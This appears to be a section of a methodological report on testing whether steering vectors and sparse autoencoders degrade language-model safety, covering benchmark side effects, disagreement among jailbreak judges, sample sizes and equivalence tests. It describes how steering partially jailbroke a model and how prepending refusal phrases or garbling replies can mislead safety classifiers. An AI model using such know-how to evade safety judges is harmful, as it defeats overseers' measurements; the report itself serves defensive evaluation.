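*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures how steering affects behaviours other than the intended one. Its 18 datasets cover nine areas: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. The main experiments used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

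They tested five steering methods, each of which computes a direction from contrasting examples. DIM and ACE remove that direction from the activations, while CAA, PCA and LAT add a vector. They steered the models to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then measured the side effects in all the other areas. Their summary measure, entanglement, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\bigl(y'_d-y_d\bigr)^2},$$

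where $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ without steering and $y'_d$ is its score with steering. Squaring the changes stops them from cancelling between datasets. If one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 6, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 6 points. The measure doesn't show whether a change was for the better, though, and changes can still cancel within a dataset.

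All five methods had substantial side effects, which depended on the combination of method, model and target. Scores for social behaviour fell most, by up to 76%. Steering against refusal often harmed moral judgement too, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

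Steering a model for a harmless purpose can still make it less safe. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to contradict its source text less often, the model became partially jailbroken, far more biased and less moral. This happened even though they applied the steering vector only to prompts that resembled a chosen type. Such conditional steering usually reduced side effects but didn't eliminate them.

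The benchmark results also show that a small average change in predictions isn't enough to establish safety, because most refusals can disappear while predictions on harmless instructions stay much the same. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. But even with it, DIM and ACE could move the Llama and Qwen models' rate of harmful answers more than half of the way from its original level, under 5%, to 100%.

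To test an SAE, a developer would have to extend the benchmark. None of its five methods replaces activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and its nine areas don't include over-refusal.

### The choice of judge can change the result

Saiyed and colleagues used three judges to score the same replies to ready-made jailbreak prompts. The table shows the mean ASR.

| Judge | What it checks | Without SAE | With SAE | Change (points) |
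|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Whether the reply carries out the harmful behaviour | 23.2% | 16.0% | −7.2 |
| WildGuard | Whether the reply has harmful content or intent | 44.8% | 41.4% | −3.4 |
| List of refusal phrases | Whether the reply lacks a stock refusal phrase | 96.0% | 96.9% | +0.9 |

With the SAE attached, the number of successful attacks fell by almost a third according to one judge, fell slightly according to another and rose slightly according to the third. The 95% confidence intervals with and without the SAE overlap for all three judges. For the HarmBench classifier, they are 16.5% to 30.0% without the SAE and 9.2% to 22.7% with it. The overlap doesn't rule out a real effect, because the model received the same prompts both times and a paired comparison would be more precise.

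The judges differ partly because they apply different criteria. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the HarmBench classifier receives a description of a harmful behaviour and predicts whether the reply is an example of it. WildGuard checks more generally for harmful content or intent, using the prompt as context. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares WildGuard with a judge that uses HarmBench's criteria. In 16 of the 17 comparisons where the two differed by at least 5 points, WildGuard gave the higher rate.

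Incoherent text makes the problem worse, because judges classify it differently. A phrase list counts it as a successful attack. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that WildGuard labelled 71% of garbled replies as unsafe, perhaps because the harmful prompt affects how it classifies the reply. A version of the HarmBench classifier labelled only 13% of them as harmful. If a tool makes the model's replies incoherent, HarmBench's classifier will mostly record an improvement in safety, WildGuard a smaller one, and the phrase list none.

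The results of Saiyed and colleagues roughly fit that pattern. Suppose the SAE turned about 8 of every 100 replies from harmful answers into garbled text. With the error rates from *AnchorRep*, the HarmBench rate would fall by about 7 points and the WildGuard rate by about 2, while the phrase-list rate would stay the same. If those replies had become ordinary refusals instead, the phrase-list rate should have fallen by about 8 points.

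This calculation is rough because the error rates come from different replies and the confidence intervals are wide. Coherent but harmless answers, or refusals in words not on the list, could also produce the pattern. Still, the three scores together give little sign that the SAE made the models refuse these prompts more often.

Judges can also make mistakes about coherent text. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) shows that adding a refusal phrase to the start of a harmful reply can make a safety classifier label the reply harmless. In many of these errors, the classifier did not label the reply a refusal. A steering vector that mainly changes the opening words of a reply could therefore change the measured ASR without changing how much harmful information the model gives.

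*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels 78.3% of the time, Llama Guard 72.0%, and a rule-based judge that looks for fixed phrases 56.0%. The rule-based judge is therefore a poor choice as the only judge. But even the HarmBench classifier differed from the human labels on about a fifth of the replies, which is larger than many of the changes that a tool test needs to detect.

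It helps to sort replies into four classes, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) does: refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent text. That study leaves incoherent replies out of its rates, but for a tool test it is better to keep them in the total and report them separately. Otherwise, if a tool garbled 80% of replies, the harmful compliance rate would be based on the remaining 20%, which may not be typical. Li and colleagues gave their judge a separate class for incomprehensible replies, and Cao and colleagues counted only coherent harmful answers but divided by the total number of prompts.

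A person should also check some replies from every version of the model, because a judge that works well on normal text may do badly on text from a modified model. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), for example, a person blindly labelled 100 replies, including 70 representative ones and 30 on which automated judges disagreed.

Capability scores have a similar weakness. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a reply, and one model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies. A developer should therefore use the same scoring code for every version of the model and check that the code can still find the answer if a tool changes the format of the replies.

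### How many prompts are enough?

Saiyed and colleagues found that substitution raised harmful compliance in only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 18.8% to 26.1% on about 218 requests. If the two runs had used independent samples of requests, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.188\times 0.812}{218}+\frac{0.261\times 0.739}{218}}\approx 0.040,$$

or about 4 points. The rise of 7.3 points is then about 1.8 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +15 points, so substitution might have had no effect or might have nearly doubled the rate. The fall in Gemma-2-2B, from 13.8% to 8.3%, is inconclusive for the same reason. The falls in the other four models are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

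A test should be large enough to detect the smallest change that would matter. A common standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the change is real. For independent samples, the number of prompts needed in each condition is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

With $p_1=0.188$ and $p_2=0.261$, this gives about 510 prompts, more than twice as many as Saiyed and colleagues used.

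But the model received the same requests with and without the SAE, and McNemar's test takes advantage of that. It ignores the requests whose outcome stayed the same. Let $b$ be the number that newly got a harmful answer and $c$ the number that no longer did. If the tool has no overall effect, the two should be about equal, and

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

measures how far they are from equal. (When only a few requests change, an exact binomial version is more reliable.) The table shows three made-up cases, each of which would produce the published increase from 41 to 57 harmful answers.

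| Newly harmful ($b$) | No longer harmful ($c$) | $z$ | Requests needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 4.0 | about 110 |
| 26 | 10 | 2.7 | about 240 |
| 46 | 30 | 1.8 | about 510 |

The last row shows roughly what to expect if a request's outcome without the SAE didn't help predict its outcome with it, in which case the paired test has no advantage. For a given net effect, the test needs fewer requests when fewer of them change outcome. The paper by Saiyed and colleagues reports only the totals, so it doesn't show which case is closest to the truth. The outcomes for each request would show this without running the model again.

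The flip counts are still needed alongside McNemar's test. If 40 requests got a harmful answer only with the tool attached and 40 others only without it, $z$ would be zero even though the tool might have changed the outcome for 80 requests.

Testing many SAEs, layers and strengths also makes false positives more likely. If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons and the tool has no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. *Measurement Artifacts* handles this with the Holm correction, which tests the p-values in order from smallest to largest. With 20 comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one misses its threshold.

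### Showing that a tool has no important effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that a tool is harmless, because the test may have been too small to detect the harm. To support a claim of no important effect, Singh recommends an equivalence test. The developer chooses a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and then tests whether the true change lies within it. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. For paired results with 80% power, the number of prompts needed is

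$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $p_d$ is the share of prompts whose outcome changes and $m$ is the margin. The formula assumes that the true change is zero, and any other value would require more prompts.

If 16.5% of the outcomes change, as in the middle row of the table above, a margin of 2 points would require about 2,550 prompts. With 218 prompts, the smallest possible margin would be about 7 points, which is nearly as large as the rise in Llama-3.1-8B. HarmBench's 400 plain requests would reduce the margin to about 5 points, so a developer who wants to rule out smaller changes has to combine several collections of harmful requests.

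Equivalence tests seem to be rare. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance. Singh concludes that the evidence offered for these claims is insufficient, not that they are false. The same caution applies to claims that an interpretability tool "preserves" a model's safety.

### When to repeat the test

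A developer should repeat the test whenever the SAE, the layer or the steering strength changes, since each of these has made a large difference in published experiments. The developer should also repeat it after attaching a second tool, because the damage from SAEs can grow quickly as more are added. The full set of attacks isn't always necessary at first. The error-preserving pass and a paired comparison on plain harmful and harmless requests take much less computing power and can show early that something has gone wrong.

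The tool also needs to be tested again on each new version of the model, even if only the numerical precision has changed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites an audit by Kadadekar (2026) in which some quantized versions changed refusal by up to 57 points, while none made with one 4-bit method changed it by more than 3. A tool tested on the full-precision model could therefore behave differently on a quantized copy. To separate the tool's effect from that of quantization, the developer should test the quantized model with and without the tool.

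Developers should run the full test on vectors and SAEs from third parties before first using them. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of eight open-source steering libraries, which lacked signatures or hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) to verify files, gave plug-ins full access to every layer and didn't log what they did while the model ran. A developer can fix part of this by recording the hash of the file that passed the test and loading only files that match it. This ensures that the test results apply to the file in use, though it doesn't show that the file is safe.
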